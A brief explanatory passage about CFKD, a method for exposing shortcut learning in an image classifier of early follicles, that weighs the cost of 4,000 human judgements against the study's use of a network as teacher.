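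CFKD has one practical advantage when nobody suspects the shortcut, because the teacher only has to decide whether an altered picture still shows an early follicle and doesn't need to have thought of size. But with four altered versions of each of 1,000 pictures, a human expert would have to make 4,000 such decisions, and the study used a network to make them all.
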